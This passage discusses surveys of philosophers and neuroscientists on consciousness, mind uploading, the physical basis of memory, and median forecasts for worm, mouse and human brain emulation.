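Identity theorists hold that experience is a physical state of the brain. Panpsychists think it is found throughout the physical world, and eliminativists deny that it exists, at least as we usually think of it. Functionalism was the most popular view among survey respondents, but only a third favoured it.

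The survey question on uploading is about what happens to the original person, so the result isn't a clear verdict against emulations having minds. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the wording as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" A philosopher could answer "death" because she thinks the emulation would feel nothing, or because she thinks it would be a conscious new person with Bertha's memories. Answers to the teletransporter question suggest how common the second kind of reason might be. In that case, a machine rebuilds someone from new matter, and 40 per cent answered "death" even though the rebuilt person would presumably be as conscious as anyone else. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, so we can't simply subtract one percentage from the other.

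Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists about memory and emulation. They received 312 responses, of which only 230 were complete. Specialists in the physical basis of memory sent 33, a response rate of 12.1 per cent of those reached. People who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference sent the other 279, a rate of 7.3 per cent. These rates are low, but the researchers told invitees only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so people couldn't easily have decided whether to take part based on their views on emulation.

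Most of the neuroscientists (70.5 per cent) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than "molecular or subcellular details". They were more divided about whether anyone could read a memory from a static brain, with 45.6 per cent thinking it possible in principle to recover at least one specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a snapshot of the whole brain that included its molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreeing.

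The survey defined an emulation much as Sandberg and Bostrom do, and respondents estimated the probability that an emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 per cent if the emulation was based on a detailed map of that animal's brain and activity recordings only from other members of its species. It was 62 per cent if recordings from the same animal were also available. These questions concern memory and behaviour, so a respondent could give either figure and still believe that the emulation would feel nothing.

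The median respondent gave an even chance of a worm emulation by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The median estimates for a human were a 10 per cent chance by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists how likely it was that a brain preserved with chemicals and cold would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. Many respondents seemed not to know how much they disagreed. When asked to guess what other neuroscientists would say, those who gave higher probabilities tended to expect higher answers.
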